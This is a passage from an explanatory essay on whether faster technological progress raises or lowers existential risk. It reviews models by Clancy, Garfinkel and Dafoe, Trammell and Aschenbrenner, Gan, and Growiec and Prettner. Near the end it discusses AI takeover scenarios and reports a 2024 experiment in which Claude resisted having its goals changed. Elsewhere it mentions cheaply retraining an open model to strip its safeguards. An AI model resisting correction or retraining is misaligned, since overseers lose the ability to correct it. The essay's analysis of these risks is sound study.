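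Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that some harms would leave nobody to learn from them. People can still learn about a fatal danger without suffering it. In 1946, physicists used theory, as Deutsch would want, to check whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But they needed to ask the question before anyone exploded the bomb, and a society that innovated as fast as possible might not stop to ask.

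### What aviation and fire show

Commercial aviation shows how much safer a technology can become when people learn from its failures. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Even if the number of passengers had grown tenfold over that time, total deaths would have fallen to a fifth of their old level.

Much of this came from studying accidents. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three of the aircraft broke up in flight. The accidents led de Havilland to strengthen the pressurised cabin against metal fatigue.

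Safety can be expensive. Nielsen puts the cost of fire protection in the United States in 2014 at more than $300 billion, or over $900 a person. His source is a report on the "total cost of fire", so the figure may include damage from fires as well as spending to prevent them. Either way, it doesn't measure how much safer people became.

Both examples involve accidents that happen often and do limited damage. Investigators can examine the wreckage of one aircraft and improve the next. The record is therefore good evidence for Wildavsky's view of ordinary technology, but weak evidence about a disaster that people must prevent at the first attempt.

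### Safety that nobody wants to buy

Nielsen gives the market much of the credit for aviation safety. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, so companies have strong reasons to prevent crashes. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. The man immediately said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how much safety the industry already supplies. He also thinks Boeing's huge losses over its 737 MAX show the system working. But those losses came after two of the aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people, and aviation safety also depends on governments, which investigate accidents and set compulsory standards.

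Markets supply safety well when the harm appears quickly, is easy to trace and falls on the customer. They do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. A house fire can spread to the neighbours, which is one reason cities have building codes and public fire brigades.

AI companies have more reason to prevent harms that embarrass them than harms that nobody will trace back to them. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment gave later companies a reason to develop ways of controlling what their systems say. A company may take credit when its biological model helps produce a new drug, but Nielsen doubts it will accept responsibility if somebody else adapts the same methods to design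 a deadly protein.

A company's safeguards may also not last once its model is public. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with obtaining pandemic viruses.

Protection that the market doesn't provide usually requires many institutions to act together, and Nielsen fears that they will change more slowly than the technology does. The money for such protection may already exist. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-security biological laboratories cost only a small multiple of what ordinary property costs in San Francisco, which is very roughly $1,000 a square foot. A rich society could probably make it much harder for disease to spread in its buildings without turning them into laboratories, but individual buyers have little reason to pay for this before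 a disaster.

### Does prevention keep ahead?

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, offers reasons why faster science might help defenders more than attackers. New technology is usually expensive at first, so governments and large companies can use it before small groups can. Most people also don't want to commit mass murder. A vaccine maker can recruit experts openly, raise money and ask other scientists to check its work, whereas a terrorist group has to do everything in secret.

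Clancy turns this into a simple model. Large organisations start with A technological capabilities, and the number grows at a rate g, so after t years they have A(1 + g)^t. Small groups gain each capability T years later, so they have A(1 + g)^(t − T). A share s of capabilities is useful for safety and a share o for attack. If only small groups attack, the ratio of safe capabilities to offensive ones is:

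sA(1 + g)^t ÷ oA(1 + g)^(t − T) = (s/o)(1 + g)^T

A higher growth rate increases the ratio, because large organisations get further ahead during the T years that small groups spend catching up. Clancy doesn't choose a value for T. If it were 20 years, the defenders' lead would multiply s/o by 1.49 at 2 per cent growth and by 2.19 at 4 per cent. Faster growth increases the ratio even if science produces more offensive capabilities than safe ones.

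The advantage disappears if small groups can use the latest technology too. Clancy considers the possibility that AI gives them a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The multiplier then becomes 1 ÷ [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]. (Clancy's appendix has a 1 in place of the last x, apparently by mistake.) With T still at 20 years, it falls as follows:

| Share of the gap that small groups close | 2% growth | 4% growth |
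|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A shorter lag has a similar effect. If AI raised the growth rate from 2 to 4 per cent but cut the lag from 20 years to 10, the multiplier would be 1.48, almost the same as before, and defenders would gain nothing from the faster science.

A good ratio also doesn't guarantee safety. At a constant growth rate, the ratio stays the same while the number of offensive capabilities keeps rising. At 4 per cent growth, small groups would have about seven times as many after 50 years. A single capability that nobody could defend against might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out attacks by governments, which get new technology early.

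There is better evidence that scientists respond quickly to a danger once they see it. Clancy notes that 4–5% of scientific papers published in 2020 were related to covid-19, compared with almost none in 2019. The US National Institutes of Health greatly increased funding for infectious disease research in the 1980s in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s because of fears about bioterrorism. The second increase is encouraging because it was made largely in anticipation of harm. But AIDS and covid-19 killed millions of people despite the research.

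### What Clancy concludes about faster science

Clancy, who wrote the paper as a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, also compares the benefits of science with the danger from engineered viruses. His preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody earning $50,000 a year, though later in the paper he gives the figure as about 60. Slightly more than half of the benefit comes from making people richer and the rest from making them healthier.

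That estimate sets extinction aside. On the same basis, science would remain worthwhile unless the new dangers killed more than roughly 0.15 per cent of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. Clancy takes his forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting shorter-term events. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than this.

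The possibility of extinction makes the result much less certain. The table shows how much the future would have to be worth for the extra danger to outweigh the benefits of faster science. Clancy uses "the future" to mean the time after a change, such as the arrival of transformative AI, that is so large that nobody can predict how today's policies will turn out.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
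|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk per year once the danger begins | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Faster science does net harm if the future is worth more than | 20,000–100,000 years of present well-being | 100–500 years of present well-being |

Someone who gave humanity even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion more years like the present would value the future at 100,000 years. So on either group's figures, Bostrom and Ord would have reason to worry about faster science.

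Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. Tournament participants who were most worried about AI also gave higher estimates for asteroids and volcanoes, 0.14 per cent against 0.01 per cent, which suggests that some were pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, futurists and biosecurity specialists estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. That study is a very small test. The tournament also took place before much of the recent progress in AI, which Clancy expects to make biological weapons easier to develop.

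He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. This combines three estimates: a one in four chance that the specialists are right, even odds that the danger still depends on new discoveries, and even odds that faster science couldn't also bring protection sooner. He acknowledges that a 6 per cent chance could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough. But he is reluctant to rely on a model so far from past experience, and would rather fund faster science and protection as separate goals.

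### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One common measure of the offence-defence balance is how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given defence. If an attacker needs at least $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. This ratio can change with the scale of the conflict, so an attacker may need more or less than $6 million to overcome a $2 million defence.

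A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an army can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes it far more than twice as effective. France had not extended the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany avoided its fortifications by attacking through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

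They find a similar pattern in models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. As both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first because they can find places defenders haven't covered. Eventually defenders cover nearly everything, and further investment by both sides helps defenders more than attackers.

An invented example reproduces the pattern. A program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally hard, so each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw. The defenders fix every flaw they find, and the attackers succeed if they find at least one that the defenders missed. The probability that the attackers succeed is 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10.

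| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Better tools for both sides therefore make the software much less safe before they make it safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect progress in AI to increase the number of flaws that both sides can find, so the same tools could be dangerous in one decade and protective in the next. The example ignores that defenders also have to get people to install the repairs.

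Not every conflict follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might, but missile defence probably doesn't. A society also has to survive the dangerous period in the middle of the table to reach the better protection at the end, which is little reassurance if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

### Building the defences first

One way to avoid the dangerous middle is to give defenders better tools before attackers get them. This is the idea behind differential technological development, a term that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces to Bostrom's 2002 paper. In biology, Bostrom wanted people to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors sooner, and biological weapons as late as possible.

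Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of partial bans, which can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, seems to have delayed some kinds of reactor by making them expensive to develop. A country can sometimes also delay its rivals. Since 2018, the United States has pressed the Dutch company ASML, which has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, to restrict its sales to China.

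Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed a related programme, d/acc, in response to people who wanted to accelerate all technology. The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin favours cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure software and better ways of checking information. He prefers protections that don't require a powerful authority, and points out that Switzerland's mountains helped its people govern themselves by making the country hard to conquer. Bostrom's 2002 list of useful technologies, by contrast, included surveillance. In 2025 Buterin added a fallback in case the defences weren't ready, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

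Both programmes depend on being able to recognise a defensive technology in advance, which is often difficult. Nielsen gives five examples:

| Technology | How it might protect people | How it might endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to strike back after a nuclear attack | Deters the attack | Can devastate another country |
| Missile shield | Stops incoming missiles | May make its owner more willing to strike first |
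| Brain-computer interfaces | May help people keep up with advanced AI | May let companies or governments influence their users |
| Vaccines | Prevent disease | An attacker could protect its own side and then release the disease |
| Geoengineering | May limit global warming | May disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it |

People often tell Nielsen that the answer in one of these cases is obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Opinions also change with fashion. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it might help protect people against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence defensive, though he has gradually come to think it might be essential for defence.

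Even his clearest examples of technologies that reduce risk can cause harm. He names flame-retardant building materials, but asbestos was a popular fireproofing material before people understood that it damages the lungs.

The idea still has some use despite these difficulties. Vaccines have saved enormous numbers of people and hardly anyone has used them as a weapon, so funding them is a good bet. The label is least reliable for technologies that don't exist yet, which is where advocates most want to use it. Nielsen suggests that people with different backgrounds should recheck each judgement as the technology develops. He also notes that the approach treats more technology as the solution to problems technology causes, which gives more power to the people who build it.

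### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The kind thing to do is to refuse, because with the chalk she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones.

They argue that safety work on AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

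- AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
- Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

They don't apply this argument to safety in general. Maintenance checklists don't normally make aircraft more dangerous, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more skilled. They also don't object to ordinary remedies, such as an antiviral drug for someone an AI system is about to infect. They present the argument as a puzzle because each premise looks plausible but few people would accept the conclusion.

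Cappelen and colleagues doubt that failure can be avoided by improving safety faster than the danger grows. All safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and it is easier to do damage than to prevent it, just as it is easier to throw a dart than to hit the bullseye. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, both would fluctuate, and a single moment when danger exceeded protection could be disastrous.

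These are good reasons to think that nobody can make the risk exactly zero. But failure is certain only if the cumulative risk grows without limit, and Ord's example of a risk that falls every century shows that it doesn't have to. Even under a constant risk, if it is small enough, failure can take a very long time to happen, and people would benefit from the technology in the meantime.

Looking only at the first failure is also a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when the police can save only the village. Saving it raises the toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They accept that the police should save the village, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that an early failure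 might prompt people to prevent later ones. Safety work might also bring the catastrophe forward by making AI look safe and so attracting investment.

The argument therefore depends on how people respond to a small disaster, like climbers after an early fall. If the climbers stop or learn to climb better, the fall could save their lives. If they start again as before, they will reach the same height a little later, and safety work would at least have prevented the first injury.

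Another reply is that people can reduce the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is usually harder to repair than to cause, just as ripples in a pond are harder to smooth out than to make. They make an exception for measures that both prevent a fall and reduce its harm. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having. An AI safeguard that limits what a system can reach if it goes wrong would be more like the handles than the chalk.

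Forest managers have faced a version of this problem. In parts of the western United States, decades of putting out small fires let dead wood and undergrowth build up, which made some later fires much worse. The managers kept fighting fires, but they began to let some burn, and to light others on purpose, where they could control them.

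## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

Technology brings both new dangers and new protections, so it isn't obvious whether faster progress makes people safer. Amodei and others want to slow AI down to give people time to prepare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks slowing technology as a whole would be a mistake. He writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

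Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have worked out a mathematical version of this argument. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) finds that speeding up all technology usually lowers the chance that people ever cause an existential catastrophe, but it also shows how doing so could raise that chance.

### Adding up the risk by level of technology

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. This level covers everything people know how to do, including dangerous things like engineering a virus and protective things like making a vaccine. The hazard rate rises with A if the next inventions endanger people more than they protect them, and falls otherwise.

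The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

To find out what speed does, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the risk by level of technology rather than by year. If technology advances at a speed Ȧ, people take dA/Ȧ years to cross a small range of levels dA. Cumulative risk is therefore:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The risk at each level of technology is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time people spend there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard rate, so the total risk falls. Suppose people must cross a range of levels that carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, after which they are safe. If they take 200 years, the total, X, is 0.2 and their chance of survival is about 82 per cent, compared with 0.1 and about 90 per cent if they take 100 years.

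Faster progress can still look reckless while it is happening. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent, rises to 0.3 per cent, returns to 0.1 per cent and then disappears. A slow society spends 50 years in each of the three stages before the risk disappears, and a fast one spends 25.

| | Slow society | Fast society |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 22% | 12% |

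After 50 years, the fast society has faced about twice as much risk as the slow one, because it has lived through the most dangerous period and the slow one is only about to enter it. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might prefer to go slowly, while someone who cares about the very long run should prefer to go fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the same point in slides for a January 2025 conference, though many people expect longtermists to prefer going slowly.

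Stopping technological progress at a constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. If such setbacks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. Even so, a world that stopped at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would last a thousand years on average, and one that stopped at 0.001 per cent would last 100,000.

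Speeding up also doesn't lower the total risk if people then slow down at a more dangerous level of technology. If they reached a level with a risk of 0.3 per cent a year ten years early, and spent those ten years there instead of at a level with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, they would add 0.02 to the cumulative risk.

If the hazard rate never falls enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration can. For example, suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard grows without limit if A rises by the same amount every year, but it stays finite if A rises by the same percentage every year, which leaves a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

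### When safety keeps its own time

The model assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a higher k means faster growth. The danger grows in proportion to technology, but separate safety measures divide it by (1 + t)^2, however fast technology grows. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2).

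When k is below 1, the cumulative risk comes to 1/(1 − k). At 1 or above, it is infinite.

| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 2 | 13.5% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | Infinite | 0% |

In this example, people would be safest if technology stopped advancing, because the safety measures would keep improving anyway. Treaties and trust between governments may be a little like this, since they seem to need time more than equipment.

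The example shows that acceleration can be harmful, but not how often it is. Many protections, such as vaccines and disease sensors, are also technologies, so they would arrive sooner if progress were faster.

### Why richer people might buy more safety

The case for speed depends on the hazard rate eventually falling, and Thorstad complained that people who expect this rarely explain why it would happen. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposed that existential risk first rises as people develop dangerous technology and then falls as they become rich enough to spend heavily on safety, which he treats as a luxury. He and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. Other economists have applied the idea to pollution.

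In their joint model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have. They consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky methods. With a constant c, the hazard rate is:

δ = c × A^α × x^β

The number α measures how fast the danger rises as technology (A) improves if people keep consuming the same share (x), and β measures how fast the danger falls as they consume a smaller share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α at 1 and β at 2 in their main illustration, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If people double their technology but consume the same amount as before, they halve x, and the hazard rate falls by half overall.

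This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise the danger would grow at least as fast as people's ability to reduce it, and people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption towards zero.

Whether people would choose safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1.5, as in the illustration, and a consumption level of 1 makes life no better than death, well-being is 1 when people consume 4, 1.5 when they consume 16 and 1.75 when they consume 64. Each quadrupling adds half as much as the last, and well-being never reaches 2. Richer people therefore gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe.

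While people are poor, they give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. At some point, they come to value a little more safety above the consumption they would have to give up for it. They then start making that trade, and the hazard rate starts to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when the two superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 per cent in the 2020s, peaks at about 0.16 per cent some 25 years later, and eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Civilisation today would have about a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself.

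These figures come from assumptions. The 0.1 per cent matches the figure that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate change. In the model, people would also have to accept giving up nearly all the extra wealth that technology could bring them. In the long run, the share of output they consume falls by 1.2 per cent a year, so after about 190 years it would be a tenth of its starting level. Total consumption still grows, by 0.8 per cent a year.

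Besides shortening the dangerous period, faster growth lowers the risk in this model because people sooner become rich enough to want strict safety rules. Expecting a richer future also gives them more reason to protect it now.

But the effect is small. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth in every future year would raise it by about 2.9 points. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests something like the second option, which is to spend a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, and says most people who worry about existential risk already try to do this.

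The comment also suggests that the case for speed may fail if the most dangerous period ahead is very dangerous. High danger alone doesn't change the result, because people who have to go through that period should still do so quickly. But it makes waiting more valuable if people can use the time to reduce the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulation. Growth makes people safer in their model largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes strict.

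If γ is 1 or less, well-being grows without limit as people get richer, and people keep accepting so much risk that catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the policy they think best. Most estimates put γ above 1, but they come from studies of ordinary decisions, such as how much to save and work. Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that nobody knows whether such decisions reveal how much extinction risk humanity would accept.

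### When the danger lies in the next step

Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which comes from remaining at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, because each year brings another chance of war. An experiment that might destroy the planet poses a transition risk, because the danger ends once people have run it and survived.

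The economist Charles Jones used this second kind of danger in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. Suppose people take ten steps forward, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation. Their chance of surviving all ten is about 90 per cent, whether the steps take ten years or a thousand. Stopping after five steps raises the chance of survival to about 95 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the idea by letting the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress, Ȧ, raised to a power, ζ. Faster progress also means people spend less time on the same steps, so its effect on total risk depends on ζ.

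| If people double their speed, the yearly risk | Value of ζ | The total risk from the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0 | Halves |
| Doubles | 1 | Stays the same |
| Quadruples | 2 | Doubles |

Jones's model is the middle case. Faster progress could more than double the yearly risk if people started new experiments before learning from the previous ones. The speed limits Koh and Sanguanmoo studied are useful for a similar reason.

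People could respond to faster progress by taking more precautions. In one version of the model, this is often enough to make acceleration safer, provided that people are already making sacrifices for safety. The result holds for precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this version is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

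Many technologies probably carry both state risk and transition risk. Suppose that people have to cross a dangerous range of technology to reach safety. Until they get there, they face a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a transition risk that depends on their speed. The transition risk is 0.05 per cent a year if the crossing takes 100 years, and it quadruples each time they double their speed.

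| Years to cross | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 71 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 20% |

The safest crossing takes 71 years, so a society that would otherwise take 200 years should speed up, and one that would take 25 should slow down. Standing still for a century would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is lower than the risk of any of these crossings, but people would still have the whole crossing ahead of them.

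In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter from 2PM, quotes a passage from that version saying that the safest rate can also have an upper limit, but still advises executives that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." In the example above, taking 25 years rather than 71 would avoid some of the state risk but raise the chance of catastrophe from 13 to 20 per cent.

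### When is a pause worth the wait?

A pause in developing AI prolongs the danger from existing systems, so it has to bring some benefit to make up for this. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause whose benefit is safety research. A month's pause lowers the total risk if:

safety learned in the month × danger still ahead > danger of waiting for the month

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, illustrates this with guesses from the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it during that time. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39. At the start, a month of safety research removes a little over 8 per cent of the later danger, which reduces cumulative risk by about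 0.12. Waiting a month to do that research adds only about 0.002, because the first systems aren't very dangerous.

Whether a pause lowers the total risk depends on how capable AI already is. After about 16 months, the existing system is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that pausing adds more risk than safety research removes. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause at any point would only add risk.

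These numbers aren't evidence that a pause would work. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, so the scenario assumes that delay is valuable.

The best time to pause also depends on how research develops. With Gan's original assumptions, a year-long pause does the most good at the beginning. But if stronger AI systems make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learned early goes out of date, the best time to start is after about nine months. This gives some support to Amodei's argument that researchers could learn little from a pause in 2023. However, waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 30 per cent to 27 per cent.

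Gan's results don't contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Gan considers delaying one technology while safety research continues, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider speeding up everything together.

### How much risk is growth worth?

If the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk, as in Jones's 2016 model, people have to decide whether to take the next step at all. They may reasonably stop even when each new step is no more dangerous than the last, because each step benefits them less as they become richer.

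For example, suppose that each quadrupling of consumption carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that γ is again 1.5. Starting from the level where life is no better than death, the first six quadruplings are worth the risk. The seventh would raise well-being by only about 0.8 per cent, which isn't enough to justify a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

Jones has since written about AI, asking how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth and how much they should spend on reducing it. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, his 2024 paper "The AI Dilemma" finds that people with an ordinary dislike of risk should be very cautious about AI if it offers only more wealth, and that even infinite wealth might not be worth the chance of extinction.

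He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of good life don't lose value the way extra income does as people get more of it, so someone might accept more risk for a cure for cancer than for another doubling of income. This fits Amodei's emphasis on curing disease. However, the benefit would go mainly to people living now, while extinction would also deprive future generations of life.

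### When safety spending comes too late

Growiec and Prettner think Jones leaves out part of the danger because he treats advanced AI as a single gamble. They argue that people could survive its arrival and still lose control later. "P(doom)" is a common name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad, such as permanently depriving people of power. Growiec and Prettner break it into four questions:

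- Will AI become able to do all economically valuable work better than people?
- If so, will it take over the most important decisions?
- If it does, will its goals conflict with human well-being from the start?
- If they don't, will they become harmful later, with nobody able to correct them?

With even odds on all four, the chance of doom is about 19 per cent. Two-thirds of that comes from AI that is harmful from the start, and one-third from AI that becomes harmful later. Growiec and Prettner don't offer these odds as a forecast.

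A delayed danger could prevent the fall in risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect. Economic growth might slowly damage the climate, pollute the air and water, or leave people without purpose. If people were still in charge, they would eventually notice and pay for protection. But if an AI were in charge and its goals had become fixed before anybody recognised the danger, it would keep pursuing growth, and safety spending would stay at zero however rich the world became.

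Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which the hazard rate rises by the same amount every year as consumption grows. If it started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving for 100 years, but only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for 200. If the rate kept rising without limit, extinction would eventually be certain.

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI to resist having its goals changed, since different goals would make it less likely to achieve its present ones. They mention a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude behaved this way. People could still retrain Claude or switch it off, so the experiment shows a tendency that might matter later but not that people will lose the power to intervene.

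Their argument also depends on AI taking over. Growiec and Prettner think this is likely because companies that leave decisions to slower human managers would lose to those that let AI decide. They even treat full automation as impossible without a takeover. This seems too strong, since people can own a business, set its aims and dismiss its managers without making its everyday decisions. But a human government could cause the same problem if it was too powerful to remove and unwilling to admit its mistakes, because wealth makes people safer only if somebody can notice the danger and spend money on reducing it.

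### What decides the answer

The direction of the effect depends mainly on six questions, and for most of them the evidence is weak.

| Question | Favours going faster | Favours going slower | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the present level of technology dangerous? | Yes | Hardly at all | Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens exist, but estimates of the risk are guesses |
| Will the hazard rate fall close to zero? | Yes, once technology is advanced enough | No, and people want as many safe years as possible | No past example; Thorstad is doubtful |
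| What makes protection improve? | Wealth and new technology | Time, whatever the pace of technology | Examples of both |
| Where does the danger lie? | In staying at a level | In steps that people could avoid | It varies between technologies |
| Does hurrying make each step riskier? | No | Yes | Individual accidents, but no measurements |
| Which technologies speed up? | All of them, or protection first | Dangerous ones first | It depends on policy |

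Protection has improved with wealth in some cases. Rich countries have greatly reduced the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain, as the Kuznets curve would predict. But global carbon emissions have kept rising as the world has grown richer. A country gets much of the benefit of cutting its own sulphur pollution, but it shares the benefit of cutting its carbon emissions with the rest of the world while paying the whole cost itself. Reducing existential risk is like cutting carbon in this respect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves this problem out because it assumes a single planner who chooses for the whole world.

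Present spending also looks far from what such a planner would choose. Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out spending on smaller disasters, which may also help against larger ones, and the cost of obeying safety regulations. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do much too little even if they care mainly about people alive today.

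Growth can make people safer even if governments behave imperfectly, as long as they become more careful quickly enough as their countries get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down would lower the total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit. That may be true of state risk in their model, but nobody has measured how severe the failures are. Trammell contributed to *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper. The critique found some strong objections and concluded that the paper shouldn't change people's views very much. The later papers answer part of the criticism by modelling transition risk and showing how growth can backfire.

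The most useful question for policy is probably which technologies speed up, because governments rarely choose the pace of all technology at once. They decide whether to fund vaccine research, license a reactor or restrict an AI model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccine development while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of everything, which is the idea behind differential technological development. Their result is therefore a reason to oppose a general halt to progress, which few advocates want, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause on one dangerous technology, especially if the pause slows growth only slightly and people use the time to make the technology safer.
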